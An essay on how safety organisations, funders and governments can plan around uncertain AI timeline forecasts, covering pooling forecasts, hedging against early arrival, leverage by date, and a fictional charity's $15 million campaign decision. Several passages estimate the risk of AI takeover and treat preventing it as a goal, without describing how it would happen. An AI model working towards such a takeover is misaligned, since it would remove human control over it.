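# How Much to Stake on Uncertain AI Timeline Forecasts

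## What it means to stake a strategy on an AI forecast

Many people who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) expect systems that will transform the world, but nobody knows when those systems will come. Charities, donors and governments that want to prepare must still commit money, people and laws, and the value of each commitment depends on the date. A research field that needs ten years to grow is of little use if the decisive systems arrive in two. If they take ten years, a campaign that spends all its backers' money in the first two leaves nothing for the other eight. Forecasts do not settle the date, since they range from next year, which Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* as the early date for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), to a century from now.

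80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) is an example of such a commitment. The careers charity announced that it would focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) and do little or no research into careers unconnected with AI. It wrote that it was "taking a bet" that might not work out. The announcement at first referred to AGI by 2030. After January 2026 the charity changed the wording to "within the next decade", explaining in a footnote that it now thinks AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030. The forecast moved within a year, but the strategy stayed the same. The change did less damage to this strategy than it would have done to one that relied on AGI arriving in 2029, because this strategy only needs AGI to come fairly soon.

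### Basic terms

*Transformative AI* is AI capable enough to cause civilisation-wide change, such as a system that doubled the world's rate of technological progress. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, uses the term this way in Forethought's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*. His two other markers are AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong and AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable. He picks this threshold because most plans need to produce results before it is reached. Plans that mature later will probably do so in a world in upheaval.

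In the discussion under *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected that these markers could come years apart and that people would argue over each one. Ord agreed that the definition was vague but kept it. Anyone can check whether a precise milestone has been reached, such as AI that can replace 99% of remote jobs, but a planner who forecasts that milestone must also forecast how its date relates to the deadline that matters. Keeping the vaguer definition seems right for planning, though it makes it harder to tell afterwards who forecast well.

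A *timeline* is a forecast of when a stated AI milestone will arrive, ideally given as a probability distribution. Ord's timeline, for example, gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years and an even chance of arriving by 2038. A timeline has to name its milestone because different milestones may arrive at different times. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin 2026), Ord suggested that a superintelligent system might still need six months to 20 years, depending on the job, to learn what an experienced professional knows. On that view, superintelligence could arrive well before transformative AI. Three periods are enough for planning: *early arrival* means transformative AI by the end of 2028, *middle arrival* means 2029 to 2035, and *late arrival* means after 2035.

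*Takeoff* is the speed at which AI advances once it does most AI research itself. Five years' worth of progress in a single year would be a fast takeoff. Takeoff and timeline can vary separately, since AI might arrive late and then advance quickly. A planner needs to know the timeline to judge how long there is to prepare, and the takeoff to judge how much they can still change once the process has visibly begun. Ord told Wiblin that a sudden jump could skip the weaker systems and manageable accidents from which societies usually learn, so anyone who intends to wait for a warning is relying on a slow takeoff.

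A *stake* is what an actor loses if the forecast behind a commitment proves wrong. A charity that hires ten people for a two-year emergency stakes their salaries and whatever those people would otherwise have built. *Ruin* is a loss that leaves an actor unable to act later, as when a charity spends its last reserve and has to dismiss its staff. A *hedge* is effort that protects against a scenario without assuming it will occur. For example, a town below a volcano can keep an evacuation plan without predicting an eruption.

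The *expected value* of a choice is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Ord gives the example of a book that takes about five years to plan, sell, write, publish and have an effect. He gives transformative AI a one in five chance of coming first. If the book would be worth 100 units in time and nothing if late, its expected value is 0.8 × 100 = 80 units. Ord had once assumed a larger discount. Even if the risk of arriving late halved a five-year project's expected value, a project that would do ten times as much good as a quick one if it arrived in time would still be worth five times as much (0.5 × 10 = 5).

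If a plan works only if AI comes soon, its expected value is the good it would do in that case multiplied by the probability of early arrival. When that probability is one in ten, the plan is better than one that works whatever the date only if it would do more than ten times as much good when it works.

*Diminishing returns* means that each additional unit of effort achieves less than the one before. The first lawyer to read a draft bill catches the worst mistakes, while the tenth may find only a misplaced comma. So the option with the highest expected value for the first million dollars may be a poor use of the fifteenth million.

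### What each kind of actor puts at stake

A safety organisation that bases its strategy on an AI forecast stakes its reserves, staff and credibility. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to the race towards superintelligence, expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and to end the year with $10 million in reserve before new donations (MIRI, 2025). That reserve would last fifteen months at its median 2026 budget of $8 million. MIRI aims for two years of reserves, which would let it hire people and start teams and projects with long horizons. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, aims for 12 months.

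Money and staff are hard to separate. Going into 2026, MIRI did not know whether it would hire one or two new people for its communications team or many more, partly because of its budget. An organisation that spends its whole reserve on one project therefore also gives up the staff it would have hired for the next. Credibility is harder to measure, but a group that names a year and sees it pass uneventfully may lose its audience for the years that follow.

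A funder stakes capital, because money granted now can't go to a later grant that might be better informed. The sums can be large relative to the recipient's reserves. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) records a $10 million gift from Dustin Moskovitz, equal to the entire reserve MIRI had expected to hold at the end of 2025. That gift, another of $2.9 million and the proceeds of the fundraiser roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. Funders can limit their stake by attaching conditions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered MIRI $1.6 million on condition that other donors matched it, so the amount it paid would depend on whether they also judged MIRI worth funding.

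Governments have more to lose, and some of it is hard to recover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for governments by a team under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A government can lose legitimacy either way. Emergency rules against a danger that never appears make the public less likely to believe the next warning, and so does a disaster that officials were warned about.

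American controls on exports of advanced chips to China are an example of a government staking policy on an AI forecast. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) cites Chris Miller, the author of *Chip War*, for the view that the real cause of the 2022 controls was the National Security Council's conclusion that such chips would drive progress in AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the beliefs that took hold among officials after ChatGPT's release: AGI was near, it would come suddenly, and whoever had it first would keep a lasting advantage. If all of that is true, delaying China's chips by a few years might decide the contest, and the lost sales matter little by comparison. If superintelligence is far off, the same controls shut American suppliers out of the high end of the world's biggest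 chip market and leave it to Chinese rivals.

The export restrictions did harm early on. The chipmaker Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion hit from new restrictions in 2025, according to *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025) by ITIF, a Washington think tank that thought the restrictions went too far. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) describes a cycle of retaliation in which China cut American access to critical minerals and rare earths.

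The rules themselves were fairly easy to undo. The Trump administration repealed one in May 2025 and announced in December that it would license sales of Nvidia's H200 chip. Reactions to the rules can be harder to reverse. Ord points out that the controls give China an incentive to make its own chips, and that by 2035 it may have had 13 years to get good at it. He says the White House had considered this danger but was focused on shorter timelines. If China does get good at making chips, no American president will be able to undo that. To know the size of its stake, a government should therefore ask what other people will build or break in response to its policy.

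### Hedging against early arrival and betting on it

Someone who takes the early arrival of transformative AI seriously can hedge against it or bet on it. Ord uses "hedging" for a portfolio of work that leans somewhat further towards early arrival than the raw probabilities would warrant, because the world would be least prepared for it. "Betting" means acting as though early arrival will happen. Ord draws no exact line between the two, but one workable test is what the actor would have left if transformative AI did not come early. For example, if a foundation thinks early arrival is 20% likely and spends 30% of its budget on it, the foundation has hedged, and it still has 70% for everything else. If it spends 95% on early arrival, it has bet, because the remaining 5% is too little to carry out its other plans.

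In the interview with Wiblin, Ord imagined a town near a volcano. Some experts expect an eruption within a year, others in ten years or more. A year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan now. But if the town prepares only for evacuation and the volcano doesn't erupt for a decade, it will have wasted years in which it could have built the earthworks. A mayor who hears "we don't know" and carries on as before is also betting on a forecast, the one that requires no action now.

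Ord thinks governments hedge too little. He recommends that they, along with academics and civil society, do more to prepare for early arrival, and by the summer of 2026 he was calling their neglect of it the bigger mistake. Wiblin added that even officials who personally expect AI soon seem to let that expectation have almost no effect on what their institutions do. Ord has the opposite worry about people who already work on AI safety. He thinks they already hedge strongly and that there is a risk they have slid into betting, though he isn't sure because the full portfolio of work is hard to know.

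Ord has reason to be careful, since nobody in the exchange counted the projects or the money. One commenter on *Broad Timelines* put the chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development at perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five, and concluded that most people should focus on short timelines. Someone with those probabilities may find the community's portfolio proportionate, though it looks like a bet to Ord. The commenter also thought that effort does more good if AI arrives soon. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) calls the amount of good that effort does "leverage" and treats it separately from probability. Another commenter denied that the community hedges well, saying that many researchers study problems other than alignment (giving AI the right goals) on schedules that make sense only if AI comes late. The disagreement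 is therefore partly about probabilities and partly about which work would help if AI arrived early. Ord's claim about governments looks safer to me than his claim about the safety community, although it too rests on impressions.

The research organisation RAND has proposed a hedge for the United States government. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises it as spending money now to preserve options. The proposal includes technology to verify possible international agreements, officials with the expertise to regulate AI, and "break-glass" plans for a crisis. Most of these would be worth having in both 2028 and 2040. Jake Sullivan, a former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman apply similar reasoning to strategy as a whole. According to UDLAP Observatorio Global's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they argue that strategy has to allow for several possible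 paths of AI development rather than assume one.

Not every actor has to hedge against every date. Ord told Wiblin that someone should be working on each plausible period, while individuals can specialise in the one where they have most to offer. A small group that works only on scenarios where AI arrives early may be part of a sensible collective strategy. Specialising becomes a problem when everyone chooses the same period, or when a group stakes so much on its chosen period that it cannot survive being wrong.

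### A running example

In a fictional example, a safety organisation ends 2026 with $20 million in reserve and costs of $5 million a year. It could operate for four years without another donation, a more comfortable position than MIRI's before its recent gifts. Campaigners ask it to fund a one-year, $15 million campaign to win emergency safeguards for the AI systems that companies are building now. The campaign is so specific to today's companies, officials and technology that it has value only if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2028.

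Paying for the whole campaign would leave the organisation $5 million, enough to cover its costs for the one year the campaign lasts. Unless donors gave more during that year, the organisation would finish the campaign with no money, at least a year before anyone could tell whether the forecast had been right.

Its directors think that early arrival is a real possibility and that the campaign is good. They still have to answer these questions:

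1. What probabilities should they give to early, middle and late arrival, when forecasters disagree so widely?
2. How should they divide their effort between work for early arrival and work for late arrival?
3. How much of the reserve should go into any single bet, even one with good odds?
4. How much risk of ruin can they accept, and what limit does that put on the campaign?
5. How fast should they and their funders spend, and how should they invest what they hold back?
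6. What should they choose if they do not trust their own probabilities?
7. Can they commit in stages, and what would they have to observe before they start, enlarge or end each one?

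## Turning disagreeing forecasts into planning probabilities

The $15 million campaign has value only if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2028, so the directors need a probability for that event. Most published forecasts are about other events. Some forecasters predict when AI will be able to do all the programming at an AI company. Others predict when AI will beat every human expert, and many of them assume that nobody slows development down. The directors have to convert these forecasts into probabilities of transformative AI by the end of 2028 before they can combine them.

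### From a published forecast to three probabilities

The first step is to choose which milestone to forecast, and the choice depends on the decision. A campaign for emergency safeguards for today's AI companies needs them in force before AI upends the world, so transformative AI is a sensible deadline. A team that protects AI companies against theft would pick an earlier milestone, such as the first model that a hostile government would badly want to steal. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things that people mean by timelines, including the first system with a given ability, the point at which human decisions stop mattering, and the death of everyone.

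The directors also need each forecaster's whole distribution, because a single year leaves most of it out. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, forecasts with the AI Futures Project. Ord's essay for Forethought gives Kokotajlo's early 2026 distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His median was 2030. He gave a 28% chance to the current American presidential term, which ends in January 2029, 35% to the next term, 13% to the one after and 24% to everything later. His forecast comes to about 28% early, 45% middle and 27% late if three quarters of the 13% is counted as middle, since three of that term's four years fall before 2036. Someone who had heard only "2030" might have ignored early arrival, the only case in which the campaign is useful.

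Many forecasts also depend on a condition that readers forget. The dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), for example, apply only if developers go as fast as is technically feasible. An unconditional probability has to include the chance that companies or governments slow down. Suppose a forecaster, Ada, gives early arrival an 80% chance if nobody slows down and a 40% chance if somebody does, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 25%. Her unconditional probability is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%. An organisation that campaigns for a slowdown should leave its own campaign's effect out of that 25%, because it will count that effect when it estimates what the campaign is worth and would otherwise count it twice.

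Once the forecasts refer to the same milestone, the directors can pool them by averaging the probabilities. Averaging the dates would mislead them. If one forecaster were certain of 2027 and another of 2045, the average date would be 2036, a year that both rule out. Averaging the probabilities gives 2027 and 2045 a 50% chance each.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Many forecasters revised their dates in November 2026 after reading METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It found that Anthropic's combined benchmark score had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the preceding nineteen months, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates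 Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other ways of analysing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

METR guessed that AI itself causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. That is about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase over the historical pace, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its historical level. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) bases much of its November forecast on that figure. If the true acceleration is 1.4, the same calculation gives only about 1.3. That would have surprised few people, since the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

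Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *前OpenAI研究员改口* that the AI Futures Project thinks a public curve supports the 1.9, but that there is much less public evidence for the 80% and the 1.7. METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, though it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

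METR also publishes a measure that depends less on one company's private information. This measure, a model's time horizon, is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. On METR's original chart, the time horizon of the leading models doubled every four months, an eightfold rise in a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

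Time horizons are hard to turn into a date for transformative AI. As Lifland and colleagues pointed out in August, nobody knows which time horizon would let AI replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite one would. AI also lags at work that requires judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The research group Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

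Forecasters who have seen this evidence still disagree. Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave his odds for superintelligence in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). He also put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year nearer 10% than 1%. Patel had just shortened his own timeline in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026). Later that month he published *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, in which the researcher Ege Erdil defended a much longer timeline.

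| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027; medians from February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
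| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027, but not far under | Collective slowdown would lengthen it |
| Christiano, in Patel, November 2026 | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year | Development does not slow |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 | |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | |
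| Erdil, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion yielding AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | |
| Ord, in Forethought, March 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038; 80% range from 3 to 100 years | |

Erdil's median is more than a decade later than the dates the AI Futures Project expects, yet he gives about a one in five chance of an intelligence explosion (a takeoff in which each gain speeds up the next) before 2029. Interpolating between Ord's figures gives roughly 10% early, 30% middle and 60% late. Ord published them eight months before METR's assessment and may have changed his forecast since. Erdil has changed his since Ord's essay, which lists Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work as 2045.

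### Why early arrival and fast takeoff tend to go together

In *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence in about a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, this takeoff would last about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029.

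In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains how AI progress could go faster. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic assessment. She starts from the finding that capabilities are advancing twice as fast as before. Growth in training compute does not explain this, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as they used to. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four- to ninefold. After allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra estimates that labour has to rise about tenfold, close to the twelvefold increase that Anthropic's staff informally report. If better AI keeps raising that multiple, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

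In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026), Tom Davidson updated strongly towards an early date but only moderately towards an explosion. He reasons from a loop in which better AI does more research labour, the labour yields more research, and the research yields better AI. He now thinks AI adds far more labour than he had believed. But researchers could still run short of computing power for experiments, and then extra labour would achieve little. He expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast even without continued acceleration.

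The main reason to expect early arrival and fast takeoff together is that AI that is good at AI research would contribute to both. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2036, the likely explanations include scarce computing power and AI's poor judgment on tasks that nobody can check, and both would also slow takeoff. The link is loose, though, because someone could discover a missing idea in 2037, when the world will have far more chips, and set off a very fast takeoff with little warning.

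### What a change of forecast reveals

The AI Futures Project's dates have moved later and then earlier. By Ord's account, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace 99% of remote jobs was 2027 a few years ago. When *AI 2027* came out, 2027 was the project's most likely single year, but its medians were somewhat later. Progress in 2025 gave some support to longer timelines. That August, Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate but had not produced the very large jumps he had thought possible.

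Forecast dates moved earlier again during 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They cited faster growth in METR's time horizons and the quality of new models. By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 (80% range: January 2027 to April 2030), and Lifland's was January 2030 (range: June 2027 to October 2070).

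Such movement is a fault only if someone could have predicted it. Suppose the directors put early arrival at 40% and expect the next METR update to move them to either 55% or 25%, with equal probability. The average is 40%, so their beliefs are consistent, even though they know they will change them. If they expected to end up at 50% on average, they should say 50% today. A coherent forecaster's expected revision is therefore zero, even if the actual revision is large. A forecaster who repeatedly moves in the same direction is probably reacting too slowly to evidence or starting from a bad model.

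This rule applies to probabilities and only loosely to median dates. It also allows many small changes in one direction and a rare large change in the other. Each uneventful year should make early arrival a little less likely, while a breakthrough can make it much more likely at once. A forecaster whose dates move slightly later for two years and then become much earlier may have been coherent throughout.

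The project brought its dates forward three times in 2026. That is weak evidence of error, since three tosses of a fair coin all land the same way a quarter of the time. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) provides better evidence. It scores forecasts against 18 months of events and finds that nearly all of them predicted slower progress than occurred. But the forecasts were all scored on the same 18 months, so one shared surprise could account for many of the misses.

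The November revision also casts doubt on the project's model. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that in August, even the most aggressive of the project's model-based distributions gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. Either something unlikely happened, METR's estimate is too high, or the distributions were too narrow. The team suspects the model was at fault but could not say firmly what was wrong with it. A planner who relies on such a model should widen the distributions it produces.

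Large swings in the forecasts also limit how long a commitment can safely last. The AI Futures Project updated its forecasts on 31 December 2025 and on 2 April, 16 August and 10 November 2026, at intervals of just under three months to four and a half months. The year-long campaign might outlast three revisions. If the directors pay for all of it in January because they think early arrival is 40% likely, they may think it is only 25% likely by April and have no money left to act on the change.

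Some apparent swings come from comparing different milestones. In November, 凤凰网 reported that Kokotajlo had changed his mind and that a superhuman AI researcher might arrive the following year. The article states the milestone and the no-slowdown condition correctly, and it compares the new forecast with his August one for the same milestone, a 50% chance before 2029. So his expectation moved by about a year or more in under three months. Comparing the new date with his August median for an automated coder, November 2027, would have shown almost no change, while comparing it with his earlier median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts would exaggerate the change.

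Other reports were more misleading. According to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, the project had to explain in January 2026 that its authors had never been confident of AGI in 2027. The project's own headlines can also confuse readers. It called its November update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", but its authors put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 at only 35–65%.

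### How much weight recent evidence deserves

Ord argues that lasting disagreement between well-informed people should leave everyone with a broad distribution. A person with a narrow one must believe that their equally informed peers are very unlikely to forecast better than they do, yet by definition peers do so half the time. The peers' own distributions are also broad. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave very different medians for when AI could replace 99% of remote jobs, but their distributions overlapped a good deal. Ord suggests that mixing the three would be a reasonable choice for a planner.

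One reply is that people who made their forecasts in 2023 were not peers of those who make them now, because they had seen far less. Ord's evidence of disagreement includes surveys of AI researchers from 2022 and 2023, and the researchers' timelines shortened by about 30% between the two. Track records also suggest that forecasters are not all peers. Todd found that superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress most, while AI experts did better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months took six to 18. Mowshowitz adds that staff at those companies had been describing the acceleration for months, and that outsiders should not have needed METR to believe them.

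The reply justifies discarding stale forecasts more than it justifies a narrow distribution. Todd's scores come from a period of fast progress, which favours the boldest forecasters, and success at predicting the next 18 months of AI may not carry over to predicting when civilisation will change. Company leaders also have a financial interest in optimism. The directors could ask every forecaster to consider the November evidence, then give equal weight to those who do. Forecasters who still disagree probably differ over something the evidence doesn't settle, such as whether AI can learn research judgment.

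Planners should be careful about giving weight to the number of forecasters who agree. Lifland, Cotra, Davidson and Mowshowitz were all responding to the same METR assessment. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, was already shortening his timelines and shortened them further after listening to Christiano. Treating these forecasts as independent would count some of the same evidence, much of it secret, several times, so it is enough to include one forecast from each line of thinking.

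### The pooled estimate

The directors choose three fictional forecasters, whose probabilities are illustrative. Ada's views are close to the AI Futures Project's. Bruno expects transformative AI around 2030, and Carla, like Erdil, thinks automation will take longer. All three have seen the November evidence and allowed for a possible slowdown.

| | Early (by end of 2028) | Middle (2029–2035) | Late (after 2035) |
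|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Bruno | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Carla | 15% | 40% | 45% |
| Pool, equal weights | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Pool, Ada's weight doubled | 47.5% | 31.25% | 21.25% |

With equal weights, early arrival gets (70 + 35 + 15) ÷ 3 = 40%. The organisation's planning probabilities are therefore 40% early, 35% middle and 25% late.

If the directors think the bolder forecasters have earned more trust, they can double Ada's weight. She then counts for half and the others for a quarter each, so early arrival rises to 0.5 × 70 + 0.25 × 35 + 0.25 × 15 = 47.5%. Doubling Carla's weight instead lowers it to about 34%. With equal weights, replacing Carla with someone who holds Ord's March distribution lowers early arrival only from 40% to about 38%, but raises late arrival from 25% to 30%.

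The method of averaging matters even less here. Some statisticians prefer to multiply the three forecasters' probabilities for each scenario, take the cube root and rescale the results to add up to 100%. That gives 38% early, 38% middle and 24% late. The drawback is that if one forecaster gives a scenario zero, its combined probability is zero regardless of the other forecasts.

If one forecaster changes her mind, that can matter more than any of these choices. If Ada cut her estimate of early arrival from 70% to 40%, the pooled estimate would fall ten points to 30%. The directors would do better to keep the three forecasts current than to argue at length about weights.

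They can add takeoff speed to the same table. Suppose they think a fast takeoff is 60% likely if arrival is early, 40% if it is middle and 20% if it is late. The chance of a fast takeoff is then 0.4 × 60% + 0.35 × 40% + 0.25 × 20% = 43%, and the chance of an early arrival with a fast takeoff is 0.4 × 60% = 24%. If they treated arrival time and takeoff speed as independent, they would multiply 40% by 43% and get 17%, which underestimates the chance of the scenario that leaves the least time to react.

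The planning probabilities imply a 60% chance that the $15 million for the campaign buys nothing. Doubling Ada's weight lowers that chance only to 52.5%.

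## Dividing effort between early and late arrival

An unlikely scenario can deserve a large share of the directors' effort if effort would do far more good there than in the other scenarios. Dividing effort in proportion to their planning probabilities, with 40% for early arrival, 35% for middle arrival and 25% for late, would not account for this difference.

*Leverage* is the amount of good that extra effort does if a given scenario occurs. A scenario's weight in planning is its probability multiplied by its leverage, so two people who agree on every forecast can still divide their effort very differently if they disagree about leverage.

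### Arguments about leverage

The simplest reason to favour early arrival is that fewer people will have prepared for it. If AI transforms the world in 2028, the few people who already work on its safety will have done most of the preparation. By 2040, governments and universities will probably have joined them. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, cites an estimate by the researcher Nikola Jurkovic that the equivalent of only 15 full-time workers deal with AI safety legislation in California. If the good a field does grows with the logarithm of its workforce, the contribution of one more worker is inversely proportional to the number already there. A newcomer to a field of 15 then does about a hundred times as much good as a newcomer to an equally important field of 1,500.

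Early arrival is also easier to plan for, because the companies, officials and technology will be roughly those of today. Ord points out in his Forethought essay that there were no large language models nine years ago, and that a burst bubble may have removed today's leading AI companies by 2035.

Another argument for focusing on early arrival is that it is more dangerous, which leaves more risk to reduce, but this is true only up to a point. If the chance of a good outcome rises with effort along an S-shaped (logistic) curve, the effect of a little more effort is proportional to *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the current chance of success. This is 0.25 at a 50% chance and just under 0.05 at a 5% chance, about a fifth as much. Someone who thinks early arrival is risky but survivable should therefore lean towards preparing for it, while someone who thinks it almost hopeless may do more good by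 preparing for a later date.

Late arrival gives money, staff and knowledge time to grow. Forethought's note on leverage puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much of AI safety, at 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would be between two and six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. That growth would help the field, but it wouldn't by itself raise the leverage of an extra dollar. If a donor's money and the field's resources both grow sixfold, the donor's share of the total stays the same, and with logarithmic returns the money does the same amount of good. The donor gains from waiting only if the money grows faster than the field or if better knowledge lets someone spend it more wisely.

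Some work also has to be done in sequence. A politician who wins a state office next year may reach Congress in the 2030s, and money can't produce a researcher with ten years' experience in a field that is two years old. So some kinds of work are valuable only if AI comes late.

Late arrival probably also means a slower takeoff, which gives institutions more time to respond. A slower takeoff might also let funders hire as many AI systems as they can afford to do safety research, before those systems become too powerful to control. But funders can't count on this. In an interview with Cotra, Wiblin discusses AI companies' plans to redirect their AI labour to alignment and security when progress accelerates. None of the companies has committed to a particular fraction of that labour.

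### Forethought's estimates

The Forethought note, published in January 2026, compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. That milestone could come before transformative AI, so the three scenarios correspond only roughly to early, middle and late arrival. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies reaches the milestone in a world much like the present one. By 2035, AI at today's level has had a decade to spread through the economy, and China has a substantial chance of leading. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead.

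Some work aims to prevent an AI takeover, and other work aims to improve the future if there is no takeover. The value of preventing a takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without one. For example, preventing an AI takeover is worth less if a small group of people then seizes power. The value of improving the future is the size of the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover.

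Two authors, Mia and Will, each estimated how good the future would be by multiplying four probabilities. They estimated each probability assuming that AI had not taken over and that none of the dangers in the rows above it had occurred.

| | Mia: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | Will: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
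| No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or great-power war | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values hold power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| They reflect well and bargain successfully with others | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Will is much more pessimistic than Mia, but both rate 2035 highest. The risk of a coup explains much of the difference between 2027 and 2035. If the United States is dominant, Mia puts that risk at 22% in 2027 and 10% in 2035. China's growing chance of gaining a decisive advantage explains much of the fall after 2035. Mia puts that chance at 10% in the 2027 scenario, 30% in 2035 and 50% in 2045, and thinks extreme concentration of power is more likely under Chinese dominance.

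Only the ratios matter for deciding where to work. The future is 0.27 ÷ 0.21 = 1.29 times as good with arrival in 2035 as in 2027 by Mia's estimates, and 0.068 ÷ 0.044 = 1.54 times as good by Will's. Someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in 2035 would therefore have more leverage in 2027 only if they could reduce it by more than 1.29 points then, by Mia's estimates, or 1.54 points by Will's. These are the thresholds in the note, 29% and 54% more.

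The same person would need to reduce risk by 93% more in 2045 than in 2035 to prefer 2045, according to Mia, or by 58% more, according to Will. Mia's 93% seems to come from an arithmetic error, because her four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the published 0.14. Correcting this lowers her threshold to about 75%.

The thresholds are based on leverage alone. If early arrival has a 40% chance and middle arrival 35%, as the directors think, early arrival needs less of a leverage advantage. Multiplying the required ratio of early to middle leverage by 35 ÷ 40 lowers Mia's threshold from a 29% advantage to 13%, and Will's from 54% to 35%.

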